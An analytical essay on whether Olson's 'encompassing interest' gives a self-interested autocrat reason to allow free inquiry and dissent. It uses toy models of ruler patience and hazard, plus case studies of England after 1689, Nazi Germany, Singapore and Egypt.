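# Whether a ruler's encompassing interest extends to free inquiry and dissent

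## Olson's argument and what it says about speech

In political economy, an encompassing interest is a stake in a society's total income large enough that its holder gains by raising that income. The economist Mancur Olson used the idea to explain why even purely selfish dictators keep order and supply public goods, such as safe roads, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. A ruler who lives on taxes collects a share of whatever his subjects produce, so he gains by helping them produce more.

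Olson worked out his argument about encompassing interest for safety, property and public works, but he hardly discussed speech. A ruler with a stake in output might well want his engineers to publish and his merchants to compare prices. It is less obvious that he would want a newspaper calling for his removal, or an open argument about whether output is worth having. Whether a ruler's interest extends to speech matters for how to judge autocracies. It also matters for the idea of a long reflection (a long, safe period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions), since some power would have to guard that period.

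### From roving to stationary bandit

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) started from the remark of a monarchist villager in southern Italy that a king owns his country as a man owns his house, and "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". The comparison grated on Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive.

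Olson's reconstruction begins with anarchy. Where armed bands steal what they find, a farmer who grows more only loses more, so he grows little and the bands find little to steal. A peaceful order would leave everyone better off, but in a large population nobody has much reason to help create it. In a society of a million, each person receives about a millionth of the gain from his contribution but bears the whole burden of making it. Bands of fifty or a hundred hunters can keep the peace by agreement, but Olson knew of no large society that had done so.

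Olson argues that large societies instead got a thief who stayed in one place. He got the idea from the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who divided much of China among themselves in the 1920s. The warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the proceeds. Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the sizeable roving army of a bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits, which seems odd at first because roving bandits move on.

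Olson explained the preference without assuming any goodwill on the ruler's part. A bandit who holds a territory and lets nobody else steal there leaves his subjects with only one thief to fear. If he takes a regular tax instead of everything, they know they will keep the rest, so they have reason to work, save and invest. His revenue then rises with their income. Because every subject is now a source of revenue, he gains by forbidding murder and maiming. He also gains from supplying other public goods "whenever the provision of these goods increases taxable income sufficiently". Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

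Olson's argument depends on the ruler's patience. An autocrat who expects to last only one more year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and with a short enough horizon he acts like a roving bandit again. Even a patient autocrat cannot fully reassure his subjects, because by definition he can overrule any judge. Olson therefore expected autocracies to do well economically for the reigns of one or two dictators at most.

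### The reciprocal rule

In Olson's example, a secure autocrat receives one third of any rise in national income. He gets one third of the benefit of each public good but pays for all of it, so he keeps spending on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by three dollars.

Let G be spending on public goods, Y(G) the national income that results, and s the ruler's share of that income. The ruler keeps sY(G) − G, which is largest where s × Y′(G) = 1, or Y′(G) = 1/s. Olson called this the reciprocal rule because the marginal return at which the ruler stops spending is the reciprocal of his share. The country as a whole would do best if spending continued until the last unit added just one unit of income. Suppose a canal costs 1 million and adds 2 million to national income. The country would gain 1 million, but a ruler with a one-third share would collect only about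 670,000 on an outlay of 1 million, so he would not build it.

An autocrat whose wants have no limit picks the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. That rate is his share of national income, so it determines how encompassing his interest is. If the rate is one third, the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars. He would have received one of those three dollars in tax, so he breaks even and stops there. A majority that ruled through elections and earned a third of the country's market income would lose two dollars by collecting that same last dollar, one in taxes and one in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has a much narrower interest, and has reason to keep extracting favours until society loses a hundred times what the lobby gains.

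McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They proved that a majority with market earnings necessarily redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. If the majority earns a large enough fraction of market income, it becomes what they called a "super-encompassing" interest, which redistributes nothing and supplies the ideal level of public goods.

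Woodruff (2001), in a harsh review of Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, objected that nothing in this reasoning requires a majority, since a clique of oligarchs or even one man would show the same restraint with a large enough share of the market. Woodruff also doubted the assumption that autocrats earn nothing in the market, given how often the families of despots own businesses. Both points seem right. They weaken the case for democracy that Olson wanted to draw from the theorem, but they don't undermine the idea of an encompassing interest. They also make it clearer that the term measures the size of a stake, not how many people have a say.

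Later models kept Olson's core argument but changed some of its results. In *Do dictatorships redistribute more?*, Kammas and Sarantides (2019) gave the ruler a weight F, between 0 and 1, on his subjects' consumption, with the remaining weight on the revenue he keeps. A higher F leads to lower taxes and a larger share of revenue spent on public services. (They call F the degree of encompassing interest, which is narrower than Olson's usage, since his autocrat has such an interest through taxes alone.) In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) found that an autocrat may even supply more public capital than a benevolent government would. In the simplest version of the mechanism, a fixed levy makes people poorer, so they work more, and their extra work raises the return on public investment, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to invest more.

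### Where speech comes in

In the 1993 essay, Olson argues that self-interest leads an autocrat to provide a peaceful order, protection from theft, murder and maiming, and unspecified "other public goods" that raise taxable income. For an autocrat who takes a very long view, he adds secure property, impartial enforcement of contracts and a stable currency. He does not list speech. McGuire gives a more concrete list: public safety, health, education, transport and other infrastructure, judicial and financial institutions, and national security. Education is the item closest to inquiry. McGuire also mentions norms of truth telling and trust, which some sociologists call social capital and count as a public good, but he sets them aside because governments do not typically produce them by investment.

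Olson's silence on speech does not exclude it from his argument. He wrote that the autocrat has an incentive to raise "the productivity of everything and everyone in his domain", and a sympathetic reader could reasonably count science or a commercial press among the "other public goods". That reading works for any speech that raises taxable income by enough. McGuire's equations represent public goods as a single quantity, G, which is an input to production alongside labour. Speech can therefore enter the model only as another such input. The model does not allow a public good to change what people want or whom they are willing to obey.

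Olson discusses free speech three pages after the encompassing interest, in a separate argument about what a lasting democracy needs. He argues that such a democracy cannot survive if individuals, including the government's leading rivals, lack free speech and security for their property and contracts. He therefore treats free speech as a condition of democracy and never derives it from what an autocrat would gain by granting it. He does connect free speech with prosperity, by claiming that the same courts protect both property and speech, but he means the courts of a democracy.

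Two smaller passages point the same way. Olson writes that in England after 1689, when Parliament had brought the monarchy under control, property rights became relatively secure "even for critics of the government". He does not say whether those critics were also free to criticise. He credits stationary bandits with most of the progress of civilisation from Sargon of Akkad to the time of Louis XVI and Voltaire, but concedes in a note that many of the more remarkable advances came from societies that were not dictatorships, among them ancient Athens, the north Italian cities and the seventeenth-century Netherlands. His explanation is based on secure property and contracts, which leaves unanswered whether open discussion also contributed to those advances.

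A ruler can personally consume only so much. Olson thought the social costs of autocrats arise mostly from their appetites for military power, international prestige and larger domains, and he noted that the Soviet dictators' preferences absorbed a large proportion of their country's output. The encompassing interest gives a ruler reason to care how well the country produces, but no reason to welcome argument over how he spends the surplus. An engineer who shows that a foundry wastes coal is helping to raise the ruler's revenue, while a pamphleteer who shows that a border war wastes lives and money is attacking what the ruler wants the revenue for. The pamphleteer might be just as right as the engineer and might save the country far more, but a ruler who wants the war for its own sake is correct to see the pamphlet as contrary to his interests.

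For the same reason, a bigger stake would not settle whether the ruler's interest extends to free inquiry and dissent. If his share rose to one, so that he owned the entire national income, then by the reciprocal rule he would supply every public good worth its cost in output. He would still value a discovery, a complaint or a moral argument only by what it added to output.

### Five kinds of speech

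Speech varies a great deal in what it adds to output, so the question has to be put separately for each of these:

- Commercial information is speech about prices, firms, products and markets, such as a merchants' newsletter that lists what wheat fetches in each port.
- Technical inquiry is research in science, engineering and medicine. A physician who compares death rates between hospital wards and publishes the figures is engaged in it.
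- Criticism of officials is public complaint about how policy is carried out, without any challenge to who rules. A near relative existed in the Soviet planned economy, where, in Woodruff's summary of Olson, customers' complaints exposed shoddy goods and suppliers' complaints exposed capacity that factory managers were hiding. Those complaints served the planners, and a letter to a newspaper about a bribe-taking inspector would be the fully public form.
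- Political dissent is speech and organisation that contest the ruler's policy, competence or right to rule. Think of an opposition party that prints a leaflet blaming the ruler for a lost war and calls a march to demand that he go.
- Moral inquiry is open argument about what is valuable and how society should be ordered, with no conclusion barred in advance. Woodruff supplies an example in passing, the right to decry the very existence of private property, and he finds it easy to imagine a country that lacks this right and still keeps property secure.

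Whether the encompassing interest covers speech may depend on which of the five kinds is at issue, because the reciprocal rule compares the taxable income something adds with what it costs, and that ratio can differ from one kind to the next. The wheat prices help traders this season, and the ruler taxes their profits this season. The physician's figures may take decades to raise income, and part of the benefit goes to foreigners whom the ruler cannot tax, so their value to him depends on how long he expects to rule. A complaint about an inspector can bring in money directly if the inspector has been stealing from the treasury. The leaflet might lead to better policy or to a different ruler, and in the second case the old ruler collects nothing from the improvement. The attack on private property might never add to income, and its author might not think that income is what counts.

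The classes also overlap. A table of hospital deaths becomes criticism of officials once someone asks who runs the worst ward. In a famine year, people can learn a good deal about the government from a list of grain prices.

### Suppressing, tolerating and protecting

The word "allow" in the question is also ambiguous. Suppose a physician traces an outbreak of fever to a tannery owned by the ruler's cousin. The ruler can suppress the finding by sending the police to seize the pamphlets that report it. He can tolerate it by doing nothing, even if the cousin's men smash the printing press. Or he can protect it by posting a guard at the printer's door and making the cousin pay for the damage, though he then has to pay the guard and face his family's anger.

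Olson claimed that the stationary bandit protects his subjects' property. Feng's subjects preferred him because he used soldiers to keep other thieves away from their property, not because he tolerated their having it. Anyone who says that the encompassing interest extends to inquiry in the same sense must therefore claim that the ruler would use his resources to defend inquirers against third parties, which is a stronger claim than that he would leave them alone.

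Olson did not apply his reciprocal rule to speech, but the same arithmetic shows how far a ruler's willingness to tolerate speech can exceed his willingness to protect it. Suppose the physician's finding is worth 2 units of national income and the guard costs 1. A ruler with a one-third share gains about 0.67 if the finding circulates. He gladly tolerates it, since toleration costs his treasury nothing, but he will not spend 1 to secure 0.67. The finding would have to be worth more than 3 before he paid for the guard. If it is worth between 1 and 3, the country would gain by defending it, but the ruler will only tolerate it, and any local bully with a grievance can stop it.

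The general order a ruler maintains gives dissenters some protection. A ruler who forbids murder to protect his revenue has the same reason to forbid the murder of physicians, who pay taxes like everyone else. This protects a dissenter's life but not his press, laboratory or job, all of which he can lose without violence.

Suppression is harder to explain in these terms. A ruler who cared only about revenue would never pay censors and informers to stop speech that raised his revenue, and he would have little reason to pay them to stop speech that left it unchanged. Real rulers do pay them, so the argument must leave something out, namely the risk of losing power. In McGuire's account, the king keeps his position indefinitely, and no spending is identified as necessary to hold it. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, points out that Olson's framework treats a ruler's tenure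 as independent of his policies.

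## What a ruler gains and risks by allowing speech

When speech can affect how long a ruler stays in power, allowing it brings him risks as well as gains. A free press might raise national income by a tenth and still leave him worse off if it also causes him to lose power years earlier.

### The value of holding power

A small model, which Olson did not write down, uses invented numbers to illustrate how the gains and risks compare. A ruler takes a share t of yearly output Y, collecting tY a year. He discounts the future at a rate r, which measures his impatience. At r = 3%, he values 100 today as much as 103 next year. Each year he also faces a probability h, the hazard, of losing power, after which he collects nothing.

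Revenue due in twenty years is worth less to him than revenue due today, because he has to wait for it and because he may not be there to collect it. The hazard therefore works just like extra impatience. Adding up all the future years gives the value of ruling:

V = tY / (r + h)

This is the standard formula for the price of a bond that pays forever, with the hazard added to the interest rate. Suppose the ruler takes 40% of output (t = 0.4) and can choose among three policies.

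| What is free | Output Y | Hazard h | V at r = 3% | V at r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2% | 800 | 235 |
| Technical inquiry only | 125 | 2.5% | 909 | 286 |
| All speech | 130 | 5% | 650 | 260 |

A hazard of 2% means an average of fifty more years in power, which is more realistic for a dynasty or a ruling party than for one man, while a hazard of 5% means an average of twenty. In the example, technical inquiry also raises the hazard slightly, because new industries can create rivals. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economic research on dictatorship, report the argument that fear of losing control slowed the spread of railways and industry in absolutist Russia and the Habsburg Empire. The example also assumes that most of the gain in output comes from technical inquiry, and the table would change if evidence showed otherwise.

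If the rulers must free everything or nothing, the patient ruler censors (800 against 650) and the impatient one frees everything (260 against 235). If they can free technical inquiry without freeing the rest, both do so.

In general, a ruler gains from allowing speech only if it raises Y proportionally more than r + h. Freeing all speech adds three percentage points to the hazard h. This raises r + h from 5% to 8% for the patient ruler, who would need 60% more output to break even, and from 17% to 20% for the impatient ruler, who would need 18% more. In the example, output rises by 30%, which is enough for the impatient ruler but not for the patient one. The two policies are worth the same to a ruler who discounts at 8%.

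The tax share t doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies the value of every policy equally. A ruler who took 60% of output instead of 40% would be richer under each policy but would rank them in the same order. So although a more encompassing interest gives a ruler more reason to build roads in Olson's account, it gives him no more reason to allow speech in this simple version.

### Why patience can count against dissent

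Olson thought subjects had good reason to be sincere when they cried "long live the king", because a patient ruler protects their property. Suppose a field is worth 100 and yields 6 a year in tax. If the ruler allows no free speech, that tax is worth 120 to a patient ruler (6 divided by his 5% discount rate), so he leaves the field with its farmer. An impatient ruler values the tax at only 35, so he seizes the field.

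Patience has the opposite effect on dissent, making a ruler less willing to allow it. Free speech brings either ruler 12 a year in extra tax but adds three percentage points to his annual risk of losing the throne. The patient ruler's throne is worth 800 to him when he allows no freedom, so the added risk costs him 3% of that, or 24 a year. The impatient ruler's throne is worth only 235 to him, so the same risk costs him about 7. He looks more liberal only because he places less value on his future rule.

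A ruler who seizes a farmer's field gains now and loses in later years. In this version of the model, the same is true of a ruler who frees speech, because he collects more tax at once but may lose later years of rule. Patience gives more weight to later losses, so it discourages a ruler from seizing land but also from allowing speech. It even weakens the case for allowing technical inquiry. A ruler who did not discount the future at all would value ruling at 2,000 whether or not he freed his engineers, since their work raises output and the hazard of losing power by the same 25%.

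Dissent can also undo some of the good that patience does for property. If the patient ruler allowed all speech, his r + h would rise to 8%, the tax on the field would be worth 75 to him, and he would now gain by seizing it. (The sum leaves out the neighbours, who would plant less after watching him do it, and any newspaper that reported the theft.)

Published models have produced similar results about patience. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999), a working paper by the economist James Robinson, is based on the idea that development shifts political power away from those who hold it. Robinson concluded that, contrary to the conventional wisdom, a regime may be more likely to be predatory the more encompassing it is and the more it values the future.

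Egorov and Sonin illustrate the same logic with an autocrat who considers sharing some power with the middle class. The middle class would then feel safer and invest more, so he would collect more tax. But it would also be strong enough to take the next step to full democracy, where he loses his privileges. With an income of 40 per period under autocracy, 60 for the one period of shared power, and 10 per period under democracy, he accepts the reform only if he values income next period at less than 40% of the same income now. A more forward-looking ruler refuses, even though he and the middle class would both prefer shared power to autocracy if it could last. In both this example and the speech model, the ruler weighs a gain now against a loss of control later, but here the reform concerns the franchise and the loss is certain rather than a risk.

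Egorov and Sonin also think that the record of modern dictatorships contradicts Olson. Hitler, Stalin and Mao held the most power and led their countries into disaster, and research cited by Egorov and Sonin found that countries benefit less the longer a dictator stays. Part of their explanation is that dictators prefer loyal ministers to able ones. An able minister is useful because he is better at telling a serious challenger from a hopeless one, but he can also better judge when changing sides is likely to benefit him. The dictator therefore accepts less competent ministers to reduce his risk of losing power, much as the ruler who censors accepts lower output.

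This evidence is at best weak support for the point about patience, because a long reign is little evidence that a ruler planned far ahead. Policies that lower the risk of losing power lengthen reigns, so one would expect long-reigning dictators to have made such sacrifices whether or not they were patient.

### If the ruler can free some speech and not the rest

Patience matters much less when the ruler can allow the speech that raises output and suppress the speech that raises the hazard. If technical inquiry is already free, freeing all other speech brings in 2 more a year in tax, but the added hazard costs the patient ruler about 23 a year and the impatient one about 7. Only a ruler who discounted the future at more than 60% a year would choose to free it, and such a ruler probably expects to lose power soon.

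The case for dissent under a self-interested ruler therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to separate the freedoms engineers need from those that serve the opposition. If they can't be separated, the ruler must allow both or neither, and an impatient or insecure ruler may choose openness. If they can, the benefits of dissent alone must outweigh its risks to the ruler, and in the example they fall far short.

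Park (2025), in *Divergence of Modernization*, found a pattern in schooling that could reflect this kind of separation. The study used data on 170 countries and found that, in autocracies that later became democracies, more secondary schooling was associated with slower growth and more primary schooling with faster growth. Park interprets this to mean that rulers treat primary education as productive and safe, but see an educated middle class as a threat and hold back development in response. The evidence is thin. Park identified the threatened autocracies by their later transition to democracy and presents the results as descriptive, and the primary-school result loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for unrest. The states that tried to separate kinds of speech offer better evidence of whether governments have managed it.

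### When speech raises growth

So far speech has raised output once and for all. Much of the case for free inquiry is that it keeps raising output, year after year. If output grows at a rate g, the value of ruling becomes

V = tY / (r + h − g)

If allowing speech leaves this year's output unchanged and affects only growth and the hazard, the ruler gains whenever it raises g by more than it raises h, whatever the discount rate. The effects of the extra growth and the extra hazard are both small in the first year and build up together in later years, so a point of growth offsets a point of hazard however patient the ruler is.

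That is a demanding standard for dissent. In the example, freeing all speech adds three points of hazard, so it would benefit the ruler only if it added more than three points of growth a year. Starting from growth of 1%, three extra points would make national income twice what it would otherwise have been in about 24 years. Technical inquiry adds half a point of hazard, so it benefits the ruler if it adds more than half a point of growth.

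| What is free | Growth g | Hazard h | V at r = 3% | V at r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Technical inquiry only | 2% | 2.5% | 1,143 | 258 |
| All speech | 2% | 5% | 667 | 222 |

Output starts at 100 in every row, and the growth rates, like the other figures, are invented. Both rulers now rank the policies in the same order, and the impatient ruler no longer prefers full openness to full censorship.

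Patience can even make a ruler more willing to allow speech, if speech lowers output at first. Suppose that freeing everything cuts output by a tenth at the start, through strikes and cancelled projects, but raises growth by four points and the hazard by three. The patient ruler gains (1,200 against 1,000) and the impatient one loses (240 against 250). Whether patience helps or hurts dissent therefore depends on when the benefits arrive. If criticism mainly stops waste, the gains come quickly and patience makes a ruler less willing to allow it. If open argument mainly leads to discoveries a generation later, a patient ruler has more reason to tolerate it, provided that the discoveries are large enough to outweigh the added danger.

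In Park's own model, the danger grows with the economy. The ruler collects rents each period and discounts them for both impatience and the chance that he will not survive to collect them, as in r + h. He can spend on the state's institutions, which raises the pay for skilled work, so parents buy more schooling for their children and the tax base grows. But schooling also produces citizens who value democracy for its own sake and are more willing to protest, and in the model each additional year of schooling has a larger effect of this kind than the last. The ruler invests heavily while the country is poor and few people are educated, then cuts back as the threat grows.

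If the cost of building institutions is low enough, the ruler develops them fully despite the danger. If it is very high, he lets them decay. In between, he stops partway and keeps the country there. Park's model deals with education rather than speech and deliberately leaves out repression and propaganda, so it cannot predict what happens when a ruler builds schools and jails the graduates who protest. But it does reveal a weakness in the simpler formula, which assumes a constant hazard. That assumption makes speech as dangerous in a poor farming country as in one full of students and engineers, which seems unlikely.

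### What the ruler stands to lose

The formula also assumes that r + h is larger than g, since otherwise the sum of future revenue is infinite and the policies cannot be compared. It treats censors as costless and assumes that prosperity does not make the ruler safer. Park, by contrast, considers rulers who gain some legitimacy by outperforming democracies, which gives them a reason to keep developing the economy for longer.

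The assumption that a fallen ruler gets nothing matters more. If the patient ruler in the first table could instead retire abroad with a pension worth more than about 667 to him, he would prefer free speech to full censorship. A ruler who expects prison or execution has more reason to censor. Even the impatient ruler would choose censorship if he counted his fall as a loss of more than about 187, which is less than five years of his revenue.

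Most people would presumably give up more than that to avoid being killed, so the result that impatient rulers tolerate dissent is fragile and best fits a ruler who can leave office safely. Egorov and Sonin describe a related model in which rulers decide whether to execute the rivals they defeat. Rulers who spare one another can allow freer information, but where each new ruler kills the previous one, every incumbent restricts the media and accepts the loss of efficiency.

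With a pension, the ruler's tax share matters to the comparison again, but contrary to Olson's argument, a larger share makes him less willing to allow free speech, because a given pension replaces less of what he would give up. A ruler who took 20% of output instead of 40% would need a pension of only about 333 to prefer free speech. This may help explain how a more encompassing regime could be more predatory, as Robinson concluded, though the mechanism in his own model is public investment.

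Some benefits of office, such as command of an army or the pleasure of being obeyed, do not grow with output. Suppose these are worth 40 a year to the impatient ruler, as much as his tax revenue under full censorship. Full censorship is then worth 471 to him and free speech 460, so he switches to censorship. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, a later version of the same paper, likewise expected rulers to underinvest where holding power brings large benefits.

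A ruler's security also matters, though safer rulers are not always more tolerant. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argued that elites block new technology and institutions that would make the elites easier to replace. They found blocking unlikely both where political competition is strong and where elites are highly entrenched. It is more likely where rulers face little competition but still feel threatened.

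The speech model gives the same pattern. If the patient ruler already faced a hazard of 20% a year, he would need only 13% more output to make up for the three points that speech adds. If he were so entrenched that speech added nothing to his hazard, any gain in output would be enough reason to allow it, though he might not still care about his subjects' output in that position. The ruler with the most reason to censor has a good chance of lasting for decades, but could lose that chance if an opposition learned to organise.

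### When censorship itself is the danger

Silencing people may sometimes make a ruler less safe, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu called a mass meeting to show how much support he had, and film of it shows his surprise at the crowd's anger. Egorov and Sonin use him, along with Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, to illustrate a dilemma. A dictator could learn what his subjects think from independent sources of information, but so could the subjects. If he controls the sources, he can't rely on what they report.

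Censorship can also make a ruler more vulnerable to a coup by his inner circle. By one estimate that Egorov and Sonin cite, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. In some of the models they survey, openness makes a coup less likely, for instance because better-informed citizens may come out to defend the ruler, which discourages plotters. In another model, the state lets moderately bad news through because citizens who heard nothing would assume something worse. Lowering one risk can raise another, since the same speech that helps a crowd gather may also deter generals from attempting a coup.

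In the first table, the hazard under censorship is 2%. If silencing everyone raised it above about 3.2%, even the patient ruler would do better to free all speech than to free none. Under separation, where he lets his engineers publish and silences everyone else, he still does better than under full openness until the hazard reaches about 4.7%, close to the 5% he would face if he allowed everything.

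## Whether secure property requires secure critics

In the speech model, a ruler could decide about property and speech separately. Olson's remarks on courts suggest that rulers may not be able to do so. If the only courts that can protect a factory from the ruler would also protect a newspaper from him, an autocrat who wants investment has to accept criticism too.

### From investors to free speech

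Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and earns 10 a year, and an investor discounts the future at 6%. If nobody will ever take the factory from him, it is worth about 167 to him and he builds it. If he expects a 5% chance each year that the ruler will seize it, it is worth only about 91 (10 divided by 11%) and he doesn't build it. With these figures, he builds only if he thinks the yearly risk is below 4%.

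A patient autocrat will promise not to seize a factory because he would rather tax it, but no judge can hold him to the promise, and his successor may prefer the quick gain from seizing it. Olson knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had all respected property and contracts. In secure democracies, by contrast, people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and investors move capital there from dictatorships even though the returns are modest.

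Olson argued that lasting democracy requires free speech. He also claimed that lasting democracy and secure property depend on the same courts, independent judges and respect for individual rights, and he called the conditions for the two "exactly the same".

His premises don't quite get him there. Investors need independent courts, and a lasting democracy needs independent courts and free speech, but it doesn't follow that investors need free speech. (Bakers need yeast, and brewers need yeast and hops, but bread does perfectly well without hops.)

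Olson's argument would extend to critics if courts depended on them to make the ruler obey. A court has no army, so when it orders a ruler to return a factory, he obeys only if somebody would make him regret refusing, such as a parliament that would stop voting him taxes or an electorate that would remove him. These people have to learn that he refused and agree on a response, which is hard if no newspaper may report the case. Olson did not spell this out, but it is probably the best version of his argument. Its weak point is that the ruler might fear only a few dozen bankers, who can tell each other about a seizure and move their money without the press.

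### England after 1689

Even if secure property and free speech need the same institutions, an autocrat may have no reason to create them. Olson thought such institutions arise where nobody can become an autocrat. Anyone who overthrows a ruler would like to take his place, since ruling is so lucrative. He fails only if the rival groups are too evenly matched for one to subdue the others. The groups must also live mixed together, because otherwise each leader could set up a small autocracy of his own. The leaders then do best by sharing power, and each wants independent judges to protect him from the rest.

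Olson's main example was England, where no side won a lasting victory in the civil wars of the seventeenth century. The restored Stuart kings might have subdued everyone, but their mistakes united almost all the Protestant factions against them. None of the victors of 1689 was strong enough to rule alone, and none wanted to give the new monarchs, William and Mary, the power to do so. They settled on a Parliament that included them all, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights.

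On this account, the institutions that protect property and critics arise because a ruler is weak, and his encompassing interest plays no part in creating them, however large his share of output.

England is also weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that property and free speech go together. The Bill of Rights protected free speech only in Parliament. The government stopped licensing the press in 1695 but went on prosecuting writers for seditious libel for more than a century, and in 1703 Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for a satirical pamphlet about religious dissenters. Yet Olson believed property was probably safer in Britain in this period than anywhere else. The landowners and merchants in Parliament could criticise the Crown and make it obey the courts, so investors apparently did not need the public to have the same freedom of speech.

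### Two legal systems in Nazi Germany

States that upheld contracts while they crushed their critics are a harder test. The lawyer Ernst Fraenkel was Jewish, but the Nazis let him practise in Berlin until 1938 because he had served in the First World War. He wrote the first version of his book illegally and smuggled it out of the country.

In *The Dual State*, Fraenkel (1941) argued that two systems of government operated side by side in Nazi Germany. In what he called the normative state, courts and officials followed the law. In the prerogative state, whose most powerful instrument was the Gestapo, officials acted without any legal limit. A case belonged to the normative state unless the authorities chose to treat it as political, and they could treat anything as political. The legal basis for this power was the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire of February 1933. In 1938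 a Saxon court held that officials could even use the decree to refuse a building permit without giving reasons.

Businesses mostly dealt with the normative state. When a record manufacturer sued the national broadcasting company for playing its records without payment, the broadcaster argued that it was important to national policy, but Germany's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. A debtor in Hamburg refused to pay mortgage interest because the Nazi programme promised to end "interest-slavery", and he lost his case. The Bavarian Administrative Court made a town honour an 1882 contract to help support its Catholic priest. But the same court denied a pedlar's permit to a woman who sympathised with the Jehovah's Witnesses, a banned sect, and would not promise to stop working on their behalf.

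In a 1936 copyright case, representatives of a music publisher argued that Horst Wessel, the composer of the Nazi anthem, had stolen the tune. The court called experts and examined the evidence in detail. Fraenkel noted that anyone who made the same accusation at a public meeting would have faced serious consequences.

So courts can handle commercial disputes with care and still give critics no protection. But the courts in these cases were restraining private firms, towns, minor officials and a broadcaster. None of them could have restrained Hitler, and Olson's investors need a court that can restrain the ruler. Fraenkel thought the prerogative state chose to hold back from the economy because the regime wanted private business to function. German factory owners were relying on the ruler's interest in output, much as Feng's subjects had.

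The fate of Jewish businesses shows how little the law protected property once the ruler's interest changed. While Jews still ran shops and factories, some courts protected them. One ruled that an insurance agent had competed unfairly by circulating a list of a rival company's directors who had Jewish-sounding names. Fraenkel argues that the courts did this because arbitrary treatment of Jewish firms would have disrupted the economy. As the Nazis drove Jews out of business, this reason disappeared and the courts stopped protecting them.

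In Hamburg a local party leader threatened to take away a tobacco shop's licence because one of its two partners was Jewish. The threat violated two orders from the Ministry of Economics, but the court dissolved the partnership anyway. By 1938 some Berlin courts were denying Jewish tenants the ordinary protection against eviction. None of these shopkeepers or tenants lost their rights for criticising anyone.

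*Fraenkel's Dual State*, a history of how the border between the two systems shifted, describes the same change in labour law. Law gradually stopped limiting those in power, and officials came to direct the courts that had once supervised them. The regime lasted only twelve years, half of them at war, so it can't show whether investors would have trusted such an arrangement for a generation.

### Singapore's ordinary courts

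Singapore has kept a similar arrangement for much longer and with far less violence. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, holds regular elections and has built a reputation for dependable commercial law. The party can change the law, so it does not need a police force that operates outside it.

In *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012), the legal scholar Jothie Rajah studied five statutes that restricted political life. A short review, *Jothie Rajah's "Authoritarian Rule of Law"* (2018), matches the statutes with the groups the state silenced or co-opted.

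| Year | Statute | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Vandalism Act | Early electoral opponents |
| 1974 | Press Act | Local newspapers |
| 1986 | Legal Profession (Amendment) Act | Lawyers |
| 1991 | Religious Harmony Act | The Catholic Church and other religious bodies |
| 2009 | Public Order Act | Civil society |

The 1986 act matters most for Olson's argument because lawyers serve both merchants and dissidents. It stopped the Law Society, the lawyers' professional body, from commenting on legislation unless the government asked. Lawyers could still argue a shipping contract in court, but their society could no longer publicly criticise a press law.

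The government also showed that it could overrule its judges. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal held that judges could examine whether the government had real grounds for detaining people without trial. Within two months, Parliament amended the constitution and the Internal Security Act to take that power away. Investors could see this happen, and the economy still grew by roughly 10% in both 1989 and 1990. They seem to have judged the safety of their contracts by how the government treated businesses, rather than by whether detained activists won in court.

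In a 2000 lecture at Harvard, the former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew cited outside reports as proof of the quality of Singapore's rule of law. Rajah records that a Canadian lawyers' group promptly rejected the claim. Lee's claim was defensible for commercial disputes, but the group had grounds to reject it for political detentions.

The government has had to keep redrawing the line between the two as new kinds of criticism appear. In 2019 Parliament passed a law against online falsehoods, and most of the early orders under it went to opposition politicians, activists and other critics. But the separation has held, and businesses have had decades to learn where the line is. This is strong evidence against the claim that property and free speech need exactly the same institutions.

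### Egypt's court for investors

Olson's autocrat can overrule any judge, but in 1979 the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat created a highly independent court. *Law versus the State* (Moustafa, 2003) traces the decision to the failure of Sadat's earlier promises. Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised nearly the whole private sector by the mid-1960s and dismissed more than 200 judicial officials in 1969.

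Sadat wanted investors back. He promised to respect property in a 1971 law, a new constitution the same year (supposedly approved by 99.98% of voters) and a 1974 investment law. Few investors believed him. True foreign direct investment came to only $442 million over the decade. Of the investment that did arrive, 81% went into services, tourism and other non-industrial activities, where owners could recover their money quickly and had less to lose if the state took over. By 1979, debt payments consumed 51% of Egypt's export earnings.

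Earlier drafts of the court's founding law all kept the judges under the president's control. The final version created a Supreme Constitutional Court that could strike down legislation and whose judges the president could not remove. The court and its chief justice nominated candidates, and the president chose new judges from among them. The then prime minister and a lawyer who helped write the first draft both told Moustafa that the court's purpose was to reassure investors. They said this two decades later, but the long run of failed promises makes their account believable. An autocrat can therefore have a reason to create independent courts, at least if he is desperate enough for capital.

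The court ordered compensation for owners whose property the state had seized. It also did much of what the best version of Olson's argument would predict. It let banned opposition politicians return to public life, and it struck down national election laws in 1987 and 1990, forcing parliament to dissolve each time. In the 1990s it made it harder to convict newspaper editors of libel. Human rights groups and opposition parties found that a lawsuit took fewer resources and was safer than a mass movement. These critics brought cases to the court and defended it when the government attacked it.

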